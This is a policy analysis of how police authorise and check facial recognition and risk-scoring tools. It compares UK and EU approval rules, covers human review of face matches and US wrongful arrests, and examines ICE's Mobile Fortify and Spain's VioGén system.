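In the UK, force policy may allow an inspector to authorise a live facial recognition deployment when, for example, there is an imminent threat to life and little time to act. The inspector must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then either authorises the deployment to continue or stops it. The guidance, as the Home Office describes it, sets no limit in hours and does not require police to delete extra data if the superintendent stops the deployment. It also leaves the validity of any arrest to the ordinary law, so the officer needs grounds for suspicion beyond the alert.

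In the EU, police may start live identification without approval only if obtaining it first is "effectively and objectively impossible", a phrase quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum. They must then request approval without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, so national law should also set a deadline for the judge's decision.

If the judge refuses authorisation, police must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. Article 5 does not say what happens to someone they have already arrested, so national criminal procedure must determine whether the arrest stands and whether a court can use evidence that officers found because of the alert. Deletion could hurt the person arrested, who may need the alert record to show why officers made the stop. National law could let a court or defence lawyer keep a sealed copy,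 if the Act allows it.

For retrospective searches in the EU, Article 26(10) requires police to request approval either before the search or without undue delay, and no later than 48 hours. It does not limit late requests to emergencies, so this route is easier to use routinely than the one for live cameras. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. By then a detective may have read the results and acted on them, and she may still remember a name after the data is deleted.

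In the UK, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without a commissioner's approval. The commissioner must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after issue. A warrant issued on a Friday may therefore run until Wednesday before anyone independent has ruled on it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and interception must stop as soon as possible. The commissioner can order the material destroyed or allow it to be kept on conditions. Anything done under the warrant before it ended remains lawful.

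The interception model protects suspects less than the AI Act does, because the state may be able to keep what it gathered. But it sets a deadline for the decision and lets a judge preserve material that someone might need. A law on facial recognition could combine these features with the AI Act's 24-hour limit for requesting authorisation.

### A missing child at a station

Suppose that at 17:10 on a Friday, parents report that their nine-year-old daughter, Amira, has disappeared. A friend says Amira planned to meet someone at the main railway station. Police have a recent photograph of her and a camera van nearby.

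| Time | London, if force policy allows urgent approval by an inspector | EU country that has adopted the missing-person exception |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:30 | An inspector decides that Amira is in immediate danger and authorises the deployment in writing | The officer in charge tries to reach the duty judge, fails, and records why police cannot wait |
| 17:50 | The camera starts, with signs telling passers-by about it | The camera starts, and the 24-hour limit begins |
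| 18:15 | A superintendent hears of the deployment and authorises it to continue | Police keep trying to reach the judge |
| 18:40 | Officers find Amira with a man she met online, arrest him after speaking to both of them, and switch off the camera | The same |
| Saturday 17:50 | The force must delete the watchlist by about this time | The latest time at which police can request approval |
| If approval is refused | The camera stops; normal deletion rules apply | Police delete the images, the alert and the other results |

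The search takes the same time in both places. The EU's requirement for independent approval need not delay it, provided the country has passed the necessary law and the force has already assessed the effect on fundamental rights. The force should complete that assessment before someone like Amira goes missing. If officers could always reach a duty judge by phone, they would not need the urgent route.

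The man's arrest may still be valid after a refusal on Saturday if it was based on what Amira told the officers and what they saw. It is more open to challenge if the only reason for it was that the camera found Amira beside him. The officers should therefore record their other grounds at the time.

In London, the purpose police choose for the deployment determines who is on the watchlist. If they treat the station as a missing-person hotspot, the policy's watchlist includes every missing person the force is looking for. They can search for Amira alone if they rely on the friend's information as specific intelligence. A watchlist with only her on it would produce almost no false positives and make the deployment easier to justify to everyone else on the concourse.

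EU police could also search the station's recordings from earlier that afternoon. Article 26(10) allows retrospective searches for a specific missing person and requires approval only for searches for suspects and convicted offenders. Police could not avoid Article 5 by delaying the live feed for a few minutes, because "real time" includes processing without significant delay. Some countries treat a search for a missing person as an administrative matter, not a criminal one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the GDPR then governs the use of the camera instead of Article 5.

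### Independent approval or police approval with later audit

The case for independent approval is strongest for planned live deployments. A superintendent works for the force that wants the arrests, and a later audit cannot undo the scanning of a crowd or its effect on someone who stayed away from a protest. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* quotes Carlo as saying that police should reserve live cameras for the most serious cases. Someone has to decide which cases are serious enough, and the force has a reason to define them broadly. Webster (2026), the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* for a "meaningful regulatory regime" that turns principles such as necessity into working rules.

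Police can reasonably object that they know the area and the people they are looking for, while a judge sees an application written by one side. Clarke reports in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* that the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, warned after the London judgment that "clumsy regulations" could "strangle" the technology. An approver who receives too many forms could also start rubber-stamping them.

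Requiring a judge's approval also does not make up for weak rules. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advised the UK against copying the AI Act, whose safeguards it called vague at best and, at worst, open to circumvention. Article 26(10) partly supports that criticism, since it lets police search before getting authorisation without showing that the case was urgent.

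Unlike those who give prior approval, auditors can see what happened. Nobody could have known from the first application that no arrests would result directly from the London rail trial. But an independent approver who received those results could have refused the next application, so prior approval and later audit work better together than alone.

The need for speed is a weak reason to exempt ordinary live deployments from independent approval. The Metropolitan Police's policy normally requires it to announce them to the public in advance, so there should also be time to seek approval. The law could require independent approval for every planned live deployment, or at least for those at protests, in sensitive places or with large watchlists.

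In an emergency, an inspector should be able to start a search for a child like Amira at once. Police should then have to ask the independent approver for authorisation within 24 hours, and the approver should have to answer by a set deadline. Police should have to make the request even if they have already found her and switched off the camera. Otherwise a force could avoid scrutiny by keeping its urgent deployments short.

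Requiring prior approval for every retrospective search would be hard to justify, because police run so many that a judge would have little time for each. A trained officer could approve routine searches of custody photographs, with an outside body checking a random sample afterwards. Searches of passport photographs should have independent approval in advance, because most people in that database have never been arrested and gave the state their pictures only to get a passport.

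## Checking a facial recognition match before acting on it

A facial recognition match is a suggestion about who somebody might be. Before officers act on it, someone has to decide whether the two pictures show the same person, and whether anything besides the pictures points to that person. People are surprisingly bad at the first task, so a sound procedure puts a good deal of weight on the second. The steps, in order, are:

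1. A reviewer decides whether the image is good enough to compare, and stops if it is not.
2. The reviewer compares the faces and records an answer before seeing the similarity score or anyone's criminal record.
3. A second reviewer compares the same faces without knowing the first answer.
4. An investigator looks for evidence that does not depend on the match.
5. An officer decides whether police now have enough to question, stop or arrest the person.

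None of the laws described earlier sets out these steps in this form. Psychologists who study face comparison recommend several of them, and Detroit police agreed to the fourth after a wrongful arrest.

### Judging the image

The reviewer should look at the image of the unknown person before seeing any candidates, because a plausible candidate may make a poor image seem good enough. A face in deep shadow or half under a hood may not be worth comparing. The reviewer must be able to reject an image as unsuitable without having to argue with the detective who wants an identification.

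Police can control the quality of a watchlist more easily than the quality of evidence. Reuters reported that the Metropolitan Police keeps CCTV stills off its live watchlist because they are not accurate enough, but a detective running a retrospective search often has only a CCTV still.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on an algorithm's answer when masks hid part of the face. A human check is therefore less independent of the algorithm when part of the face is covered.

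Matches are also harder to check when the person is a child. In the first experiment of *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), students looked for a person among eight passport photographs that software had picked out as similar. They were right for 45.1% of adults but only 39.0% of children aged 6 to 13, even though the two photographs of each child were taken about six years apart and those of each adult nearly ten. Police searching for a missing child should insist on a recent photograph.

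### Comparing the faces

Australian passport staff use facial recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software lists the eight most similar faces in its database, and an officer decides whether the applicant is among them. White and colleagues, in their second experiment, gave this task to 24 passport officers who did it daily at work, seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Everyone had 18 seconds for each list, and half the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant.

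The passport officers got 48.1% of the lists right, and the untrained group got 47.6%. The examiners, who had more training and spent much of their working day on detailed comparisons, got 69.1%. Years of service made no difference in either professional group, but the passport officers' individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else. They did better because they chose the wrong face less often, which is the error that can get an innocent person arrested. But seven people is a small sample, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from natural ability or regular feedback. It does show that a force could end up with a reviewer who scores 20% if it appoints its longest-serving officers without testing them.

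Police work may be harder than this test because the test used passport photographs that met strict quality rules, which CCTV images do not meet. But a detective can spend much longer than 18 seconds on each list.

People also make matching errors when the person is present. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

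Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. Many users also receive no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

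### Keeping the algorithm's answer out of sight

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 12 pairs of faces to volunteers in Maryland. They told one group that a computer had already judged each pair "same" or "different", told a second group that a person had, and gave a third group no earlier answer. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

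The labels still had an effect. When two different people appeared under the label "same", volunteers accepted the match 25% of the time, compared with 17% under the label "different" and 19% with no label. The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before saying "same". Telling reviewers to look harder is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, and telling them to disregard the label may not work either. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them.

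Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested whether people could correct a system that was usually right. The 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. They were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. On the few pairs that the system got wrong, some participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's, and accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%.

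Despite these results, there are still reasons to keep human review rather than rely on the machine alone. The experiment counted a wrongly accepted match and a wrongly rejected one as equally bad, but police should treat a false match as worse because it can put someone in a cell. A reviewer can also check facts that the pictures don't contain. Still, the results make it hard to defend a system whose only safeguard is an officer who looks at two faces and a score. The participants were members of the public, but the passport study gives little reason to expect officers to do better.

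It can help if reviewers judge a match before seeing the algorithm's score. Hua and colleagues cite research in which combining independent human and algorithm answers outperformed either alone. Software can hide the score until the reviewer has saved an answer, then log any change to it.

A suspect's criminal record may mislead the person checking a match more than the score does. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare an image of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the highest scorer as looking most like the robber, but were no more likely to pick him. In the other task, they randomly assigned biographical details instead, and 51% of those who picked someone chose the man labelled as having convictions for similar crimes. Another 26% chose the man labelled as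 being in prison at the time of the robbery, apparently missing that this gave him an alibi.

The comparison between scores and records is weak because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the record task were black. Most participants also failed an attention check. But hiding a person's criminal record while a reviewer compares faces has almost no downside, because the reviewer is unlikely to need it for that task.

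The best way to lay out the candidates is less clear. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing them one at a time, as some police forces do with eyewitnesses, so that reviewers do not just pick the closest match on the list. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, instead found that when the person was not on the list, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces at once. The study had 180 participants and used lists of 50 faces modelled on the Italian police system. Participants first had five seconds to memorise the target's face, so the study was partly a test of memory. Neither layout yet has enough evidence to support making it a legal rule.

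### Adding a second reviewer

An invented example can illustrate the value of a second reviewer. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags eight of the ten and raises five false alerts. Each reviewer accepts 95% of true alerts and 30% of false ones.

With one reviewer, officers stop an average of 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 listed people and 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 wrong people a day. If two reviewers must agree, and each decides independently, the chance that both accept a false alert is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, so officers stop an average of 0.45 wrong people a day. Both reviewers accept a true alert about 90% of the time, so officers stop an average of 7.2 listed people.

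| Invented arrangement | Wrong people stopped | Listed people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5 | 8 |
| One reviewer | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.45 | 7.2 |
| Second reviewer sees the first answer and leans towards it | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Second reviewer always agrees with the first | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Two separate reviewers, but one false alert is a near double | 1.1 | 7.2 |

A second reviewer adds no protection if they simply agree with the first. The force still pays for both reviewers, and its log records two approvals for each wrong match they accept.

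The fourth row is based on a milder effect. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people were about 1.3 times as likely to accept a false match when it was labelled "same" as when it had no label, and the effect was the same whether the label came from a computer or a person. If the second reviewer is swayed that much, the 30% rises to about 39%. Real reviewers may well defer more, because the volunteers were filling in a paper survey and didn't have to contradict a senior officer.

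The last row shows how a lookalike limits the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one of the five false alerts is about a man who closely resembles the suspect, and every reviewer accepts him but accepts each of the other four only one time in eight. A single reviewer then lets through 1.5 false alerts on average. Adding a second reviewer who works separately cuts this only to about 1.1, because both accept the lookalike. This problem is inherent in face searches, since the software picks out people who look alike. Howard and colleagues note that humans and algorithms may make errors because of the same facial features.

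Where no exemption applies, Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires separate review, which the software needs to support. It should send the second reviewer only the two images and hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has saved their own. Disagreements should go to a trained examiner rather than be settled by seniority.

### Finding evidence that does not come from the match

Having two reviewers check a match cannot protect a person who happens to look like the offender. Police need separate evidence connecting that person to the crime. Several wrongful arrests in the US happened because police treated a repeat of the match as new evidence.

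Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. A man had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and a facial recognition search using a still from the shop's video had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The state police report warned that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then showed a lineup that included Williams's photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft itself, only the same video that the still came from.

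In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A facial recognition search had matched her to a 2015 police photograph, which the victim then chose from a lineup. The victim had met the offender, but the lineup was not independent of the search. Software that searches a huge database will usually find someone who resembles the offender, whether or not the offender is in it, and an honest witness may pick that person. Police needed no expertise in comparing faces to see Woodruff's pregnancy as a reason to doubt the match.

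In other cases, police could easily have checked the match. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after a false match in 2019, although he had a receipt that placed him about 30 miles from the crime. Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition, so the judge had no reason to ask about it.

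Williams sued, and the city of Detroit settled in June 2024. Under the agreement, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed by a photo lineup. Before holding a lineup based on a match, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of past cases in which police used facial recognition to obtain arrest warrants. A court can enforce the settlement for four years.

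Detroit's lineup rule is the most useful part for anyone drafting a law elsewhere, because it addresses how the mistake happened. A ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have prevented Williams's arrest, because the detective also had a witness.

If a blurred still is the only lead, this requirement may leave police unable to take the case any further, and some offenders will benefit. The words "independent and reliable" also leave room for argument. For example, living near the shop is independent of the match but true of thousands of people. Under a national rule, evidence could count as independent only if police could have obtained it without the match, or if it could just as easily have cleared the person. Phone location data, stolen property and a receipt like the one Parks had meet that test, but a witness's choice of the matched photograph does not. The rule should also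 require investigators to record anything that points away from the suspect, and to tell the judge or prosecutor that the case began with a face search.

### Deciding what to do, tool by tool

After these checks, an officer still has to choose between doing nothing, asking questions, stopping the person and making an arrest. Each option needs more justification than the one before. The time and evidence available differ so much between the three tools that one set of instructions will not fit them all.

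| Step | Live alert | Retrospective candidate list | Phone app on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Reject a blurred or covered face within seconds | Judge the still before running the search | Take another photograph if the first is poor |
| First comparison | An officer in the van or control room compares one pair | A tested reviewer checks every candidate, with ranks and scores hidden | A colleague elsewhere compares the pair |
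| Second reviewer | Rarely possible before the person walks away | Needed before police approach anyone as a suspect | Needed before an arrest that relies on the match |
| Independent evidence | Answers and documents at the stop | Whereabouts, phone data, property | Documents, and records that do not depend on the face |
| What a match alone should justify | A short conversation | Further inquiries | A few more questions |

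For a live alert, the officers on the street are in effect the second check, but they are not independent because they know the system has matched the person. They can reduce the influence of the match by asking Daniel for his name instead of asking whether he is the burglar. If he shows credible documents in another name, the officers should let him go or write down why they do not believe him. That rule might have shortened the stop of Shaun Thompson, who showed officers several documents. Officers should not count a lack of documents against him, since people in England do not generally have to carry them.

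Fixed cameras put the reviewer farther from the person being identified. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police attached 15 cameras to street furniture and let officers monitor them remotely, Computer Weekly reported. The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). A remote reviewer has to describe the person over the radio, so officers on the street could stop the wrong person even after a correct match. Sending them the camera image would reduce that risk.

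The detective who searched for the shop burglar can take her time checking all ten candidates, and the burglar may not be among them. Tests of the UK's national search found higher false positive rates for black and Asian subjects, which is another reason to insist on a second reviewer there.

### What the police figures on live alerts can show

The first detailed outside study of London's live facial recognition cameras found frequent errors by both the software and the officers checking its matches. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the Metropolitan Police's trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) and counted 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the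 software had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

Officers accepted at least 14 false alerts. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were also false, they accepted at least 47% of the false alerts (14 of 30). The invented reviewer above, who accepts 30%, makes this error less often.

The software has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, when the force counted ten false alerts. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in the calendar year 2025, or about three arrests for every 10,000 people scanned. The force reported 12 false alerts for that year in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

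The reported rate of false alerts for 2025 was 0.56%. If that represents 12 false alerts, there were about 2,100 alerts that year, and roughly half led to an arrest. An alert that didn't lead to an arrest was not necessarily a mistake. The person may have been obeying the court restrictions that put them on the watchlist, or may have walked away before officers reached them.

The human check does not seem to have improved in the same way. Officers stopped six of the ten people (60%) in the annual report's false alerts. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the figures cannot show whether London's reviewers are better or worse than in 2019.

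Figures from smaller forces need even more care. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But at London's rate of about one false alert per 290,000 faces, a force scanning 180,000 would have no false alerts more than half the time. The London rail trial had produced only one alert by June 2026, and it was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Apparently nobody on the watchlist whom the system could recognise had walked past.

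The police's own counts also depend on officers discovering their mistakes. If someone disappears into a crowd after an alert, nobody learns whether the match was right. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct alert, officers don't stop the person on the watchlist, and the force may record the alert as false. The figures also leave out people on the watchlist whom the camera missed.

The Metropolitan Police says that of the more than 1,400 people arrested up to the annual report, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. The cases of the rest, a substantial minority, had ended otherwise or were still open. Big Brother Watch objects that arrest totals also leave out the officer hours behind each arrest. The objection is fair, since nobody can tell from a count of arrests how many of the same people ordinary police work would have found.

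The force says no false alert has led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch says facial recognition has caused false arrests in London, and cites a news report about a 59-year-old roofer wrongly identified as having stolen £300 worth of IKEA furniture. Both statements can be true if the arrests followed retrospective searches of stored images rather than live alerts. This is one reason to publish the same figures for retrospective searches as for live cameras.

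At the current rate of false alerts, requiring a second reviewer for live alerts could do more harm than good. Of the 2,100 alerts, 12 were false. If reviewers performed like the hypothetical ones described earlier, the second reviewer would prevent about 2.5 wrong stops a year and cause officers to miss about 99 correct ones. That might be acceptable if each wrong stop led to a night in custody, but most of the recorded ones ended within five minutes. It makes more sense to keep stops from live alerts short and courteous, and to use the second reviewer for candidate lists, where a mistake can lead straight to an arrest.

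### Mobile Fortify and face checks on the street

This procedure is hardest to apply when the match comes from a phone app used by an officer who can arrest someone on the spot. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that finds and deports people without legal status, uses an app of this kind called Mobile Fortify. Customs and Border Protection developed it from technology already in use at ports of entry. The app has been used more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

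An officer photographs someone's face, and the app compares it with government records. According to The Independent, ICE officers in one Florida operation photographed two Guatemalan men whom a state trooper had stopped, and the app indicated that one had received a notice to appear in court.

In La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says that officers must confirm possible matches through established procedures and additional information, and that the results are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement. On paper, this is stricter than a ban on relying "solely" on a match, because it would also rule out an arrest based mainly on the match and partly on an officer's impression.

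The rule is hard to follow on the street. The app shows possible matches together with biographical information, the combination that misled people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. The reviewer is also the officer who took the photograph, and who already had some reason to suspect the person. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union argues, in Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, that ICE is using the technology in the conditions that produce the most false matches. The article also mentions poor lighting and people who turn away from the camera.

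A version for local police goes further in removing the human comparison. Cox (2026) reported from an ICE document, in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, that ICE plans to offer it to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local officers already have access. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the app searches more than 250 million records and replies with a text message. The message either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a reference code to get more information from ICE.

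An officer who receives only a code has no second picture to compare, so any check of the faces has to happen at ICE. That could be an advantage, because a trained reviewer who has not met the person and does not know why the officer was suspicious could compare the two images before ICE released any details. The officer would have to wait a few minutes, and the law would have to specify how long police may hold someone during the check and what happens if no answer comes.

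The department classes the app as high-impact and was still analysing its effects, according to La Nación. The White House memorandum requires an impact assessment. If the assessment was still unfinished after April 2026, the department needed a waiver to keep using the app.

Opponents want restrictions that go further than a better checking procedure. Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, arguing that the app collects biometric data well beyond what Congress has allowed, Dnews reports. The same month, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill that would limit such apps to identification at ports of entry.

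The department defends Mobile Fortify by saying it speeds up arrests and has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. This could be true, because a correct match can clear someone as quickly as it can incriminate them. But the number of scans is not evidence of this. To test the claim, ICE would have to record what the app returned for each scan, what the officer did next and who the person turned out to be, and let someone outside the agency count the mistakes.

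## Checking police risk scores and AI-written reports

A risk score is harder to check than a face match because it forecasts something that has not happened yet. The police response can also change the outcome. If police protect a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, either the score was wrong or the protection worked.

An AI tool's errors can also go unnoticed when its prediction leads police not to act. Kent Police has used a tool that predicts whether officers can solve a minor assault, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of UK systems. If the force closes a case because the tool predicts it is unlikely to be solved, it may never find out whether officers could have solved it.

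A reader can check an AI-written report against a recording, but the text does not show where the errors are, because an invented sentence can read as fluently as a true one and an omission leaves no visible gap.

### How VioGén produces a score

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or ex-partner will attack her again. The system covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Officers had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which contains the current protocol.

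Suppose Elena tells police in Valencia that her former partner threatened her outside her office. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the protocol forbids Elena to fill it in herself. The 2019 version had 35 indicators covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) lists as an indicator whether the man has attacked other people or animals in the past year. Officers are supposed to let the woman tell her story and take the answers from it rather than read out a questionnaire.

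The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of the indicators present. The current weights are secret, but Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit by a group that examines algorithms, gives the thresholds for an earlier version. A total above about 9 meant low risk, above 22 medium, above 35 high and above 45 extreme. The designers wanted few dangerous cases to be placed in the bottom level, but they also matched the levels to the resources available for protection. The line between medium and high therefore partly reflected how many women police could protect.

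Elena's risk level determines which protection measures are compulsory and how soon police must reassess her. After the first reassessment, the limit is 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high, 30 days for medium, and 60 or 90 days for low. Since 2019, a second calculation has checked for signs of lethal violence. If it finds them, the system alerts the judge and prosecutor and recommends an expert assessment.

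### How often officers change it

Officers are widely reported to leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas gives this figure in both the Spanish and English versions of its audit. The English version (Eticas, 2024) introduces it with the words "our data shows", but both cite a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The figure therefore predates both the form police adopted in 2019 and the present system, so it can't be taken as the current rate.

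Even in 2014, the figure could not show whether officers were rubber-stamping the scores, because they might have had good reasons to agree with most of them. Officers had also already influenced each score by filling in the form. Police officers interviewed for *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a University of Valencia assessment, said that almost every indicator requires judgement. For example, one officer may regard a man's jealousy as extreme and another may not.

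The current protocol allows officers to redo the initial form until they send the file to court, and they must complete the final version within 72 hours. An officer who disagrees with the risk level could change an answer, and nobody would count that as a change to the score. An inspector would need every version of the form to see how much influence officers have.

### What the evaluations found

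A 2016 study by López-Ossorio and colleagues, which Martínez Garay reanalyses, followed 407 cases for three months. It treated every level above the lowest as a prediction of risk.

| Prediction | Women | New report within three months | No new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some risk | 196 | 17 | 179 |
| No appreciable risk | 211 | 3 | 208 |

Women in the first group were about six times as likely to make a new report, so the score contained useful information, but more than nine in ten women in that group made none. The study is too small to test the upper levels, since only one of the 407 women was at high risk and none at extreme risk.

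It counted new reports, not new attacks, so if a man attacks a woman again and she does not go back to the police, her low score looks correct in the data. This could be a particular problem for women born abroad, who are overrepresented at the lowest risk levels, according to a poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues. The government attributes this to their suffering fewer repeat attacks, but they may just report fewer.

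According to the poster, between 2015 and 2021, foreign-born women who had previously gone to the police were killed at five times the rate of Spanish-born women who had done so. However, these rates are per million women in the population, not per case. Foreign-born women also suffer and report more violence, so the gap does not prove that VioGén underrates their risk. The gap is still a good reason to publish the data that would show whether it does.

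The poster lists VioGén risk levels for 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016 after making a report, and 64 of them were in the bottom two levels. Critics often point to such deaths, but most women in the system are at those levels, so most deaths can occur there even if the risk to each woman is lower. In 2013–15, the killing rate was about 0.01% of cases at the lowest level and 0.32% at the high level, so VioGén put the groups in the right order.

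The lethal-violence alert has the opposite problem, because it flags far more cases than end in a killing. In an average month of 2024, about 11,000 cases carried the alert. About 16 women who have previously made a report are killed each year, and the alert would identify roughly 13 of them at best. If judges jailed the man in every flagged case, they would detain about 846 men for each killing prevented. This figure is rough because it compares a monthly average with a yearly total, but it supports the poster's conclusion that an alert can justify more protection for a woman without justifying detention of the man. A reviewer therefore needs to know which decision the score will influence.

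Eticas also interviewed women who had been through the process. *The External Audit of the VioGen System* reports that more than 80% of them described problems with VioGén. Their accounts are evidence of how police collect the information, but not of how well the formula predicts. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* adds that when someone attacks a woman with a low score, those running the system cannot tell whether the score was a mistake. A record of the officer's reasoning would at least show whether police had missed a fact or the formula had given it too little weight.

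### What the new version changed

VioGén-2 replaced the original VioGén system in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), a notice from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. A new protocol followed in the summer of 2025.

It removes the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women given that label later suffered serious attacks. Everyone now starts at low risk or above. The new label is more accurate, but it may not bring much more protection, because a low-risk woman with no court order in force can still wait up to 90 days between assessments, the same as under the old bottom level.

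The Ministry of the Interior also states that the system does not learn from data or adjust its own thresholds, and that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. But the detailed rules only let officers raise the risk level, so an officer who thinks it is too high cannot lower it.

The ministry could easily replace the 2014 figure. Its *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) already has a separate category for cases assessed under the new protocol. The ministry could add how many of the risk scores in those cases officers raised, and by how much.

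The AI Act's oversight duties may never apply to VioGén. Martínez Garay reads the Act as covering only systems that can adapt after deployment, which would exclude VioGén. But the Act's definition says a system "may" adapt, so a fixed formula is not excluded for that reason alone. A national law could avoid this dispute by requiring human review of any score that influences a police decision, however the software calculates it.

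### Rules that only let officers raise the level

A serious argument for Spain's rule is that a risk level set too low can lead to a woman's death, while extra police protection restricts the man very little. The rule also stops an officer who is overworked, or who tends not to believe women, from lowering the level.

The rule also has drawbacks. Moving Elena from medium to high risk increases her minimum number of reassessments from about 12 a year to 52, if she stays at that level. The additional 40 leave officers less time for other women. The rule also gives an officer who thinks a score is too high a reason to alter the answers on the form, which hides the disagreement and makes the data less accurate. And the ministry gets no record of the cases in which officers thought the formula was too cautious.

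The protocol provides some ways around the rule. For example, police can generally deactivate a case while the man is in prison, so they do not need to lower the score to stop protecting a woman he cannot reach.

An upward-only rule makes much less sense when a score affects the person it describes. Durham Constabulary in north-east England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide whether to offer an arrested person a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. HART was a machine-learning model trained on five years of custody records. *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) explains that it used 34 predictors to forecast whether the person would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or no offence in the next two years.

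Only people whom HART rated "moderate" risk were eligible for a four-month contract that let them avoid prosecution and a criminal record if they kept to it. Someone wrongly rated high or low lost that chance. An officer who could only raise scores could not have helped someone HART had rated too high. The force has since stopped using the tool.

### A procedure for reviewing a score

The officer handling Elena's case could review the score in five steps:

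1. Before the software shows a level, the officer writes down the level she expects and the facts that matter most to her.
2. She then looks at the software's level and names the facts that support it and those that contradict it, including any the form does not ask about.
3. She goes back over the indicators marked "not known", and tries to fill in those that could change the result.
4. She keeps, raises or lowers the level, and gives a reason in every case.
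5. If she wants to lower it, a second trained officer has to agree before police reduce Elena's protection.

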